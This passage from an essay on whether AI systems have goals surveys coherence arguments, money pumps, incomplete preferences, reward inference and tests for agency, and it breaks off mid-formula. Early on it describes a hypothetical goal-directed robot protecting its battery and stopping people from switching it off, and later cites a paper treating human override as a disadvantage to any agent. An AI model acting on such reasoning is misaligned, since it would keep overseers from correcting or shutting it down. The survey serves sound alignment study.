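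The function also doesn't help predict what the robot will do, because an observer has to look at the list to know which twitch has utility 1. By contrast, a robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its battery and to stop people from switching it off, since both would allow more twitching. AI researchers call such steps convergent instrumental subgoals, because they help with almost any goal. The robot with the list takes none of them. If it breaks down at noon, the observer can still describe it as maximising utility by choosing a function that assigns 1 to breaking down at noon.

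Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. If a 1-or-0 function mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but the error results only in a sore toe. The fear makes more sense for functions that encode a broad goal and get one of its central concepts wrong.

Shah thinks that intelligence alone would not give the twitching robot a goal. One could build a robot with a part that predicted the future very accurately but had no effect on how it twitched. He agrees that nobody would build it, but that reflects what people choose to build rather than what intelligence requires. He does not think that future AI systems will lack goals. He expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to pursue a goal most of the time, because a function that someone can write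 down must be fairly simple. This is close to the goal-based account, which holds that it matters whether the function is inside the system and guides it.

In a review of Shah's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, accepts his main argument but doubts that it applies to the essays he criticised. She reads those essays, most of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, as claiming only that if an agent has goals, then expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim. Shah replies that many readers came away believing a stronger claim.

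Kosoy also thinks that powerful AI systems will need goals, because making sophisticated long-term plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah's counterexample is Google Maps, which plans but pursues no goal, since a person decides whether to follow the route. It ranks routes, as the coffee robot's scoring module did, but doesn't act to get anyone to the destination. Kosoy answers that Google Maps works inside a map that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and could learn from it that resources are useful for almost anything. This dispute is about what capable systems need, which Kosoy agrees the theorems can't settle.

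### A cycle that costs money

Coherence arguments have more force when utility can depend only on what an agent ends up with. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and $1.00, and will pay one cent for each swap it likes. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and $0.97. After 33 rounds of this money pump, it has an apple and one cent.

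Write u(apple, 100) for the utility of having an apple and 100 cents. If the three swaps maximise utility, then

u(quince, 99) > u(apple, 100),
u(pear, 98) > u(quince, 99),
u(apple, 97) > u(pear, 98).

Together these imply that u(apple, 97) > u(apple, 100). No utility function over fruit and money can satisfy this if more money is always better.

If utility can depend on the history, though, the swaps are easy to explain, because the agent may like trading in this order. Grace compares the agent to a traveller who pays to go to Paris and pays again to come home. He is back where he started with less money, but the airline has not exploited him, because he wanted to spend time in Paris.

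Limiting utility to outcomes still doesn't exclude the twitching robot. Suppose each twitch uses some of its battery charge, and it could also keep still. If utility depends only on the remaining charge and always rises with it, the robot should have kept still. But if every level of charge has the same utility, twitching is as good as keeping still. To show that the robot fails to maximise utility, we have to assume that it values charge, and this is the kind of premise that Shah says the argument leaves out.

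Yudkowsky replies that training supplies the premise. Reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes gives lower scores to a policy that runs in circles, and natural selection similarly works against animals that do. A system that valued circular trades for their own sake would not last long. This is a good reason to expect fewer wasteful cycles in systems trained this way. But the premise comes from facts about training, as Shah said it would have to, and it concerns the specified objective. The system might learn a general concern for outcomes, or only a large set of habits that happen to score well.

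### Coherence as a pressure

Grace grants that any behaviour could be coherent but raises two objections to Shah's argument. First, even if a utility maximiser could do anything, some behaviour may be much more likely than the rest. Second, coherence depends partly on what happens inside a system. Suppose the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has real preferences that don't favour this series of twitches. An observer can still construct a utility function that makes Alex look coherent, but if Alex notices the conflict between its preferences and its twitching and can fix it, its behaviour will change.

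Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a better membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it ends up paying $6 for a membership without morning classes. An observer could say that it likes agreeing to things, or likes this exact sequence. But suppose the mechanism behind its choices favours having a membership, having a better one and saving money, but weights them differently in different comparisons. Then Assistant-Bot is wasting money by its own standards, and has a reason to make the weights consistent.

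Grace expects such repairs to leave a system much as it was, with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. The same pressure can come from designers who improve the system or from competitors who exploit its mistakes.

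The pressure to become coherent may still have no effect. AI Impacts lists four conditions for losses to change an agent without outside help: the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to matter, the agent responds by trying to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. The third condition might fail because the agent concludes that losing money is good, since it approved of every swap. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet many still violate the independence axiom when choosing between the gambles in the Allais paradox.

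Shah largely accepts Grace's argument, but he thinks it starts with a system that already weakly has goals. It may explain how such a system comes to have them strongly, but he had been asking why an intelligent system must have goals at all. Grace herself says that the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a more basic objection. He says Shah has shown that utility maximisation, when defined by behaviour, can't explain what it is to have a goal. Grace appeals to internal preferences instead but doesn't say what they are, except to suggest in a footnote that they are whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo says this brings back the behavioural definition. He compares utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. A similar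 score might help real doctors decide which patients to treat first, but it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, because a liver is made of cells and tissues, not health points.

Grace tries to show that internal preferences are real. She describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but she expects only the second to drive off eventually. The example shows that things that behave alike now can have internal differences that affect what they do later. It doesn't fully answer Ngo, because the people in the cars already have preferences, and he wants to know which parts of a machine would play the role of those preferences.

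### Prediction as a test

Ronny Fernandez thinks we can separate the twitching robot from agents with goals by asking how best to predict them. Most people would predict a chess program better by looking for good moves than by working through its code by hand, so it is useful to treat the program as trying to win. By contrast, a program can predict the twitching robot by just printing the next twitch. A program that instead modelled the whole world, calculated the results of every possible twitch and selected the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. This remains true if the twitches follow a long list with no pattern, because the longer program would also have to contain the list, inside its utility function.

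Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser. In his looser version, a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as a maximiser is that person's best way to predict it. Shah objects that the looser version depends on what the observer knows. Some of Shah's relatives talk about their laptops as if the machines wanted things, and given how little they know about computers, this may be their best way to predict what the laptops will do, but it doesn't give them reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world.

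The version about programs avoids this problem because the length of a program doesn't depend on the observer. Switching between any two programming languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which can decide the result for a small system like the tray machine but matters less for a large one. The proposal improves on the trivial construction because a utility function now counts only if it shortens the description. But it still measures how well a description fits behaviour, so a system could pass without containing any state that represents the goal.

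### Options that an agent leaves unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. He argues that the theorems people cite in support of it don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit expected utility exactly when they meet four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity (roughly, that no prize is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else). Their theorem doesn't establish that an agent loses anything by violating these axioms. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete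 class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Suppose an agent prefers a violin and a dollar to the violin alone, but ranks a boat neither above nor below either of these. The agent isn't indifferent between the boat and the violin alone, because if it were, adding a dollar to the violin would make it prefer the violin and dollar to the boat. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

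The gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. It may swap the violin and a dollar for the boat, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It may then swap the boat for the violin alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps, and Thornley suggests a rule that prevents this: if I previously turned down some option, I will not choose anything I like strictly less than that option. Under this rule, the agent refuses the violin alone because it has already given up the violin with the dollar, and it keeps the boat.

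Thornley shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, reasons backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and it prefers B. The rule can force it to take C only if B is worse than A. In that case C is also worse than A, so turning down A could only lead to something worse, and an agent that had looked ahead would have taken A.

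The rule depends only on the agent's past choices, though. Suppose that after swapping the violin and the dollar for the boat, the agent could swap the boat for the violin and two dollars. If it refuses the first swap, it misses a better deal without breaking the rule. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans before it starts.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book on money pumps, objects that once the agent has the boat, the earlier offer is gone and gives it no reason to refuse the violin. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced artificial agents might do, and they might follow the rule whether or not reason requires it. Another critic suggests that an agent following the rule gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete, since each refusal limits its later choices. Thornley agrees that this could happen, but only after the agent has turned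 down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time. Shah accepts most of what Thornley says about the theorems but thinks it unfair to expect an informal summary to mention every assumption. Thornley's argument defeats the claim that incomplete preferences guarantee losses, but it gives less reason to expect that training would produce an agent with this rule.

The tray machine's picks are complete, but on Thornley's view its preferences may not be, because a system with a gap in its preferences still has to pick when forced to choose, and may do so arbitrarily. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem for the preference data that developers use to train AI systems. People who provide this data generally have to state a preference even when they find the options incomparable, which can make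 a perfectly rational person look less rational than they are.

More choices can sometimes reveal a gap in an agent's ranking. Suppose the agent picks the violin over the boat, later swaps the violin for the boat, and then refuses to swap the boat for the violin and a dollar. If it cares only about what it ends up with, likes money and hasn't changed its mind, no complete ranking fits these choices. Without the assumption that it cares only about what it ends up with, the trivial construction explains these choices too.

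Completeness also matters for safety. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. It acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to the agents in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can shut down, because he deliberately gives them incomplete preferences.

### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

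So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and has looked for a utility function that matches its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) equals its policy π. The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

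Suppose an agent faces one situation with two actions, press and wait, and always presses. Let R give 1 to pressing and 0 to waiting. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for pressing | Reward for waiting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Press |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Press |
| Presses whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Press |

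In the first row, the agent wants to press and succeeds. In the second, it wants to avoid pressing but always chooses the wrong action, like the man in Rubinstein and Salant's example who always chooses what makes him least happy. In the third, it follows a fixed rule and wants nothing in particular. The three pairs also work with any number of situations. The reward in the first pair is then 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, which is Shah's construction applied to each action.

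Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward. Watching the agent for longer can't help, since the observer already knows what it would do in every situation.

Guessing wrongly what a person wants can lose them a lot of reward. Suppose a helper must press or wait on someone's behalf, and the person's reward is 1 for one action and −1 for the other. The wrong action gets −1 when 1 was available, a loss of 2. If the helper doesn't know which action the person wants and flips a coin, it gets 0 on average, an average loss of 1. If it favours either action, its expected loss is greater than 1 whenever the person wants the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result of this kind. Whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

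Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out these three pairs, because all three are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 10,000 bits long. No pair that fits the policy can have a much shorter program, because applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. But the policy's program needs only a few more bits to produce any of the three pairs. The first pair needs an instruction to reward whatever the policy does and another to choose the highest reward. The second needs those instructions and two minus signs. The third needs only a reward of zero.

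The minus signs also create a problem for any sensible explanation of someone's behaviour. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. The second pair is only slightly longer, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Fernandez's test has the same problem. It can rule out goals for the twitching robot, but when it finds that a system is best described as maximising R, a description of it as minimising −R is almost as short.

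These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and everything else is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider correct is longer than the three trivial ones, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three trivial pairs, but one could build others that meet the requirement.

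The observer therefore needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If someone presses 88% of the time and waits 12%, the value of pressing must be about 2 higher than the value of waiting, because e² is about 7.4 and 88/12 is about 7.3. This assumption excludes the reversed pair, but it leads the observer to mistake systematic errors for preferences, such as inferring that someone who keeps losing at chess wants to lose.

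Other assumptions concern people's biases or what they are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think humans must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. An observer could also study people in cases where she already knows what they want, work out how they plan, and assume they plan the same way elsewhere.

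Looking inside the agent may also help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers some outcomes in its environment to others. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. The paper argues that such an agent must have a persistent state to track which of two opposite goals it has. But finding that state wouldn't be enough to identify the goal. One would also have to find out how the program uses it, because the rest of the program could either maximise or minimise a number attached to winning.

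Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call on this hand, though the first seems to fit a player who wants money and the second a player who wants to seduce Bob.

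To interpret the programs this way, we have to assume that the variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning stands for that chance, but brain states have no labels. In practice, people would watch Alice in other games, including some where she knew Bob's cards. If she kept calling when she was sure to lose, they might decide that she wanted Bob to win, but they would have to assume that she was not just very bad at poker.

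## A thermostat and a blue-shooting robot as tests of internal goals

A typical electronic thermostat stores the temperature its owner has chosen, say 20 degrees, and checks a sensor every few seconds. It switches the boiler on when the reading is more than half a degree below 20 and off when the reading is more than half a degree above. This looks much like what the goal-based account requires. The stored number specifies what to achieve, the comparison sorts readings into too cold, too warm and near enough, and the result controls the boiler. Yet few people would say that a thermostat values 20 degrees. If its owner turns the dial to 17, it holds the room at 17, and it would be strange to think she had overruled the thermostat.

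*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that seems to have a goal until someone looks at its program. It rolls forward, sweeps the scene with a camera and averages the colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the blue part and moves on. Anyone who watched it destroy one blue object after another would say it was trying to rid the world of blue.

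### A hologram, a lens and a candle

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that displays a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. A robot that wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector. Next he covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot does nothing to stop him, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence makes no difference, because the module could understand holograms perfectly while the laser kept following the old program.

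One could reword the goal to fit the robot's behaviour, saying that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except in the case of holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve and concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal was the department's, and nobody put it into the code.

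The two programs are more alike than they seem, because each compares a reading with a stored number and acts on the result. The lens doesn't show a difference between them either, since a candle under the thermostat's sensor has a similar effect. The boiler stays off while the room goes cold, and the thermostat does nothing about the candle.

The thermostat keeps the boiler on until the reading rises, so it makes up for an open window by running the boiler longer. The robot fires and moves on whether or not anything blue is left. The thermostat's set temperature is a condition that its actions tend to bring about, while the robot's threshold only determines when it fires. The thermostat is therefore the better candidate for having a goal, yet most people don't think it values anything. Either the goal-based account needs a further condition, or most people are wrong about thermostats.

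### Treating a thermostat as a believer

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1979 that we may ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He added that ascribing beliefs is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, a thermostat could believe that the room is too cold.

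The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general theory of mind on a similar idea. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

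Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. He considers the objection that this would include the lectern he is speaking from. We could say the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. He answers that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy lets us predict things we could not have predicted in any other practical way.

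Dennett holds that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. Belief might still seem to depend on who is watching, since an engineer can predict a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs, and Martians who were good enough physicists could predict us the same way. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by anyone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

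For Dennett, the thermostat is about the most minimal case worth considering. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but even this is generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve. At most, it believes that something has too much of some property, and that if it wants to reduce that property it should take a certain action. Its internal state is about this particular boiler only because a wire connects the thermostat to it.

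Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition connects its internal states in more ways to the room and to one another, and makes the machine harder to move to a water tank without rebuilding it. Once we can't think of any other job it would fit, Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He argues that only a complicated interior could meet his criterion for belief in an interesting way, even though the criterion looks purely behavioural.

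The same method supports attributing less to the blue-shooting robot than to the thermostat. If we credit the robot with a desire to destroy blue things, we predict its behaviour well among solid objects but badly in the room with the hologram. We could add a false belief that the hologram is solid, then another about the lens, but we would be choosing the beliefs to fit the behaviour, as we did with the lectern. Anyone who knows the robot's short program can predict all of this from the design stance. Dennett doesn't try to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and desires and systems that are useful to treat as if they did, so on his view both machines are near the bottom of a scale that also includes people.

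### A representation that does some work

Other philosophers distinguish true agents from systems that only behave like them. Fred Dretske held that a system acts for a reason only if an internal state represents something and causes behaviour because of what it represents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, list him among those who deny that a thermostat is truly an agent.

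An older kind of thermostat shows why. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools, until it touches a contact and closes the boiler's circuit. The bend carries information about the temperature, but the circuit would also close if somebody bent the strip with pliers. The information does explain why the strip is there, but only because an engineer chose the strip for tracking temperature, and that reason was the engineer's rather than the thermostat's. Similarly, the number for blue sets off the laser because a programmer decided that it should. On this view, neither machine has a goal of its own.

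Through learning, what an internal state indicates can come to help explain behavior. Suppose, for example, that a bird eats a red berry, finds it bitter and avoids red berries from then on. The state that registers red now makes the bird turn away, and it acquired this role because the red berry was bitter. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes Dretske as trying to base intentionality (the property of being about something) on learning, and Dennett as preferring to base it on evolution.

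Suppose two thermostats have identical circuits, but one left the factory with its rule for 20 degrees and the other arrived at the rule by trial and error. Awkwardly, only the second could have a goal in Dretske's sense, even though both will behave alike from now on and for the same physical reasons. Bennett, arguing against Dennett's use of evolution, says that we can attribute thoughts and wants to an animal without implying anything about how it came to be that way. In his view, what matters is how the animal relates, and would relate, to its surroundings. That seems right if we want to predict what a machine will do, but its history may matter more if we want to know whose goal it is.

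A representation can also be present without affecting behaviour. In the comments on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that acts exactly like the first. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. Unlike Alexander's robot, this one has an internal standard of value. The lens can also be said to deceive it, because its grid now shows a blue cell where there is a yellow object.

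Wei Dai asks what this robot really wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One commenter thinks it wants fewer blue cells in its grid, in which case tampering with the camera would be as good as shooting. Another thinks it wants to take whichever action its model predicts will leave the fewest blue cells in the world. We can read the robot's utility function, but it is defined over the robot's model, so something else has to connect the model to the world.

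### If the heater cooled the room

We can avoid deciding what a state represents by changing the world and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

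Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose that experimenters put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The figures swap, and an agent that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice changes so that it usually slips.

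Further changes can show which results the mouse cares about for their own sake. The experimenters might make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these identify a system's decisions and the variables it is trying to improve. One assumption, that every agent responds optimally to each change, is false for most real mice.

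Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. At a reading of 18 the thermostat switches the heater on, the room drops to 16, and the heater stays on. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, they do not count it as an agent. But its designers would presumably have made it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. The test gives the same result for the blue-shooting robot. If its laser stained things blue instead of destroying them, the robot would still fire at anything blue, although its builders would have written a different program had they known. This agrees with Alexander, who also attributed the goal to the builders.

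Wei Dai's robot also fails, even though it contains a utility function, because it predicts that a shot will remove blue whatever the laser does. An engineer could make the thermostat pass this trial just by adding a circuit that reverses its output whenever ten minutes of heating have left the room colder. The test therefore detects sensitivity to consequences rather than internal standards, and a very simple system can have that sensitivity even when a more complex one lacks it.

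Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning like thermostats. In their view, the training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because nothing in it changes after training. They consider it an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them. For the office coffee robot, though, looking at the training process could mislead, because training responds to cups on desks while the finished robot may be steering by blue carpet.

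The method's result also depends on what the observer includes in her model. If she leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse goes, she will conclude that the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raises a related problem in a comment on Kenton's forum post about the paper. Before using the method on a physical system, we have to decide what counts as its policy and what counts as a representation of its influence on the world. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers.

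One of the paper's authors replied in the same thread that a reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He wanted to separate such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. A human would qualify because it can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. This distinction is closer to what people mean when they deny that a thermostat has goals, though he described his thoughts on it as half-developed.

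### A goal for every machine

The intentional stance lacks a rule for deciding when a set of beliefs and desires fits a system, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo give a simplified one. They describe a system only by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor readings. An observer then imagines an environment for the system, called a teleo-environment, which need not resemble the real one. This environment receives the system's actions and sends back readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system can't see. If no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once, the observer may say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success.

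McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, in an environment where success comes at the first step whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including the lectern's.

A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs specify exactly what it does. Deterministic systems can meet this requirement, and no others can. If a machine flips a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always going left and by always going right, so at least one of those policies does at least as well.

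For a deterministic system, the observer can use an environment in which every departure from the system's actual behaviour is penalised. Suppose that the thermostat's readings are warm or cold at random, whatever the boiler does. At each step, the action the thermostat would take brings success with probability 1/2, while any other action rules out success for ever. A system that always acts as the thermostat does will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that first deviates at the third step has had only two chances, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75. Deviating only after certain readings is also worse, because those readings may come up. The thermostat's policy is therefore uniquely optimal for a machine that believes the boiler has no effect on the temperature and one wrong switch would make success impossible.

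The same recipe works for the blue-shooting robot because it is also deterministic. The recipe adds beliefs to the twitching robot's 1-or-0 utility function. McGregor and colleagues call the result in a sense a no-go theorem, because it means we can't identify agents simply by finding behavior that is optimal for something. They describe what it is to behave as if one were an agent and leave open whether being one takes more, so they don't conclude that thermostats are agents.

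Which beliefs fit a system's behaviour also depends on the goal attributed to it. In one of their examples, the system needs to succeed only once. Its first step leads to success and situation X nine times out of ten, and otherwise to failure and situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y, and it needs action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. Since it has already succeeded if it is in X, only its choice in Y matters, and the best policy is always to choose B. An observer who ignored the first success would think that the system believed it was in Y, even though X is more likely. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the proofs and shows that an observer can always choose some interpretation under which beliefs change by ordinary Bayesian updating. But she has to choose it, because many other interpretations fit the behaviour equally well.

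McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to rank these interpretations, but suspect that considering the limits on what a system can remember or compute may help. A classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver suggests how. The driver must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Flipping a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory. An observer who assumed he had a perfect memory would see no reason for the coin flips.

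### Many clues and many movements

Bennett proposes that explaining behavior by wants and thoughts is worthwhile only if the explanation unifies episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal runs after one meal, swims after a second and climbs for a third, guided sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. The simplest description that covers all these occasions is that the animal could get food and did something that would get it. This description also lets us predict that the animal will probably dig if food is underground, which we couldn't predict from a list of its past movements alone.

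Bennett adds that we need some reason to expect the pattern to continue, because so many separate habits could all lead to food by coincidence. The reason could be that natural selection kept those habits because they bring in food, or that the animal learned from experience which movements bring in food.

The blue-shooting robot fails this standard, as the sea creature does. The thermostat also fails, since one kind of reading always produces one kind of output, but Bennett thinks it has the basic structure of a goal because it does whatever its reading indicates will bring the room to a certain temperature. A vending machine doesn't have even that structure for the goal of taking in coins, because it does nothing to get them.

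His condition also helps with the robot's apparent mistake about the lens. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at windblown bits of bark. We can say that it mistakes the bark for flies if it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark. The robot does nothing to blue or yellow things except shoot them, so nothing in its behaviour makes yellow the wrong target. Its shots at yellow things are errors only by its builders' standards.

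Dennett's improved thermostat would do much better. It could learn about the cold from its sensor, from shivering people or from the date, and respond by lighting the boiler, buying fuel or sealing a window. If we ascribed to it the goal of keeping the room warm, we could predict what it would do when the fuel ran out, even if we had never seen that happen. An observer could still construct an environment that punished every departure from its policy, but she would have to know the whole policy first. She could work out new behaviour from the ordinary goal without knowing the policy. Researchers can measure this gain in prediction, whereas the theorem about deterministic systems would apply to both the improved thermostat and the original.

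It is less clear whether the improved thermostat would value a warm room. One commenter on Alexander's post argues that even with Wei Dai's robot, it makes little sense to ask what it actually wants, because the robot has no use for the question. People do, the commenter says, because they have a further capacity to consider what they want and say that their behaviour has got it wrong. Another commenter replies by imagining a robot that can also answer questions. When asked what it wants, it says that it would like to make babies happy and rescue someone's grandmother from a burning building, but it then goes back to shooting blue things.

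## Measuring whether a mouse in a maze has a goal

Dennett and Bennett both tie wants to prediction, but neither gives a way to calculate how much a supposed want helps an observer predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of the same behaviour. The first is based on the assumption that the system is trying, with more or less skill, to get a particular result, and the second on the assumption that it acts at random. The score is how much better the first prediction is than the second, so having a goal becomes a matter of degree.

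### One turn at a junction

A mouse at a junction can smell whether a piece of cheese is on the left or the right, and it turns one way. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A causal model of this needs three variables: S for the side the cheese is on, D for the mouse's turn, and T for whether it gets the cheese. To test for a goal, an observer treats D as a decision variable, one the mouse may be setting to achieve something. She then adds a utility variable U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. U is her hypothesis about the mouse's goal, and nothing in the mouse has to correspond to it.

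Next she works out how a mouse with this utility would behave. Real mice make mistakes, so she allows for every level of skill. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, she takes the most random policy that achieves it, because a more regular policy would include assumptions that don't follow from the goal. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) At the junction, these policies turn towards the cheese with probability

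q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The number β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it turns at random, at high values it nearly always finds the cheese, and at negative values it tends to avoid it. The general formula is

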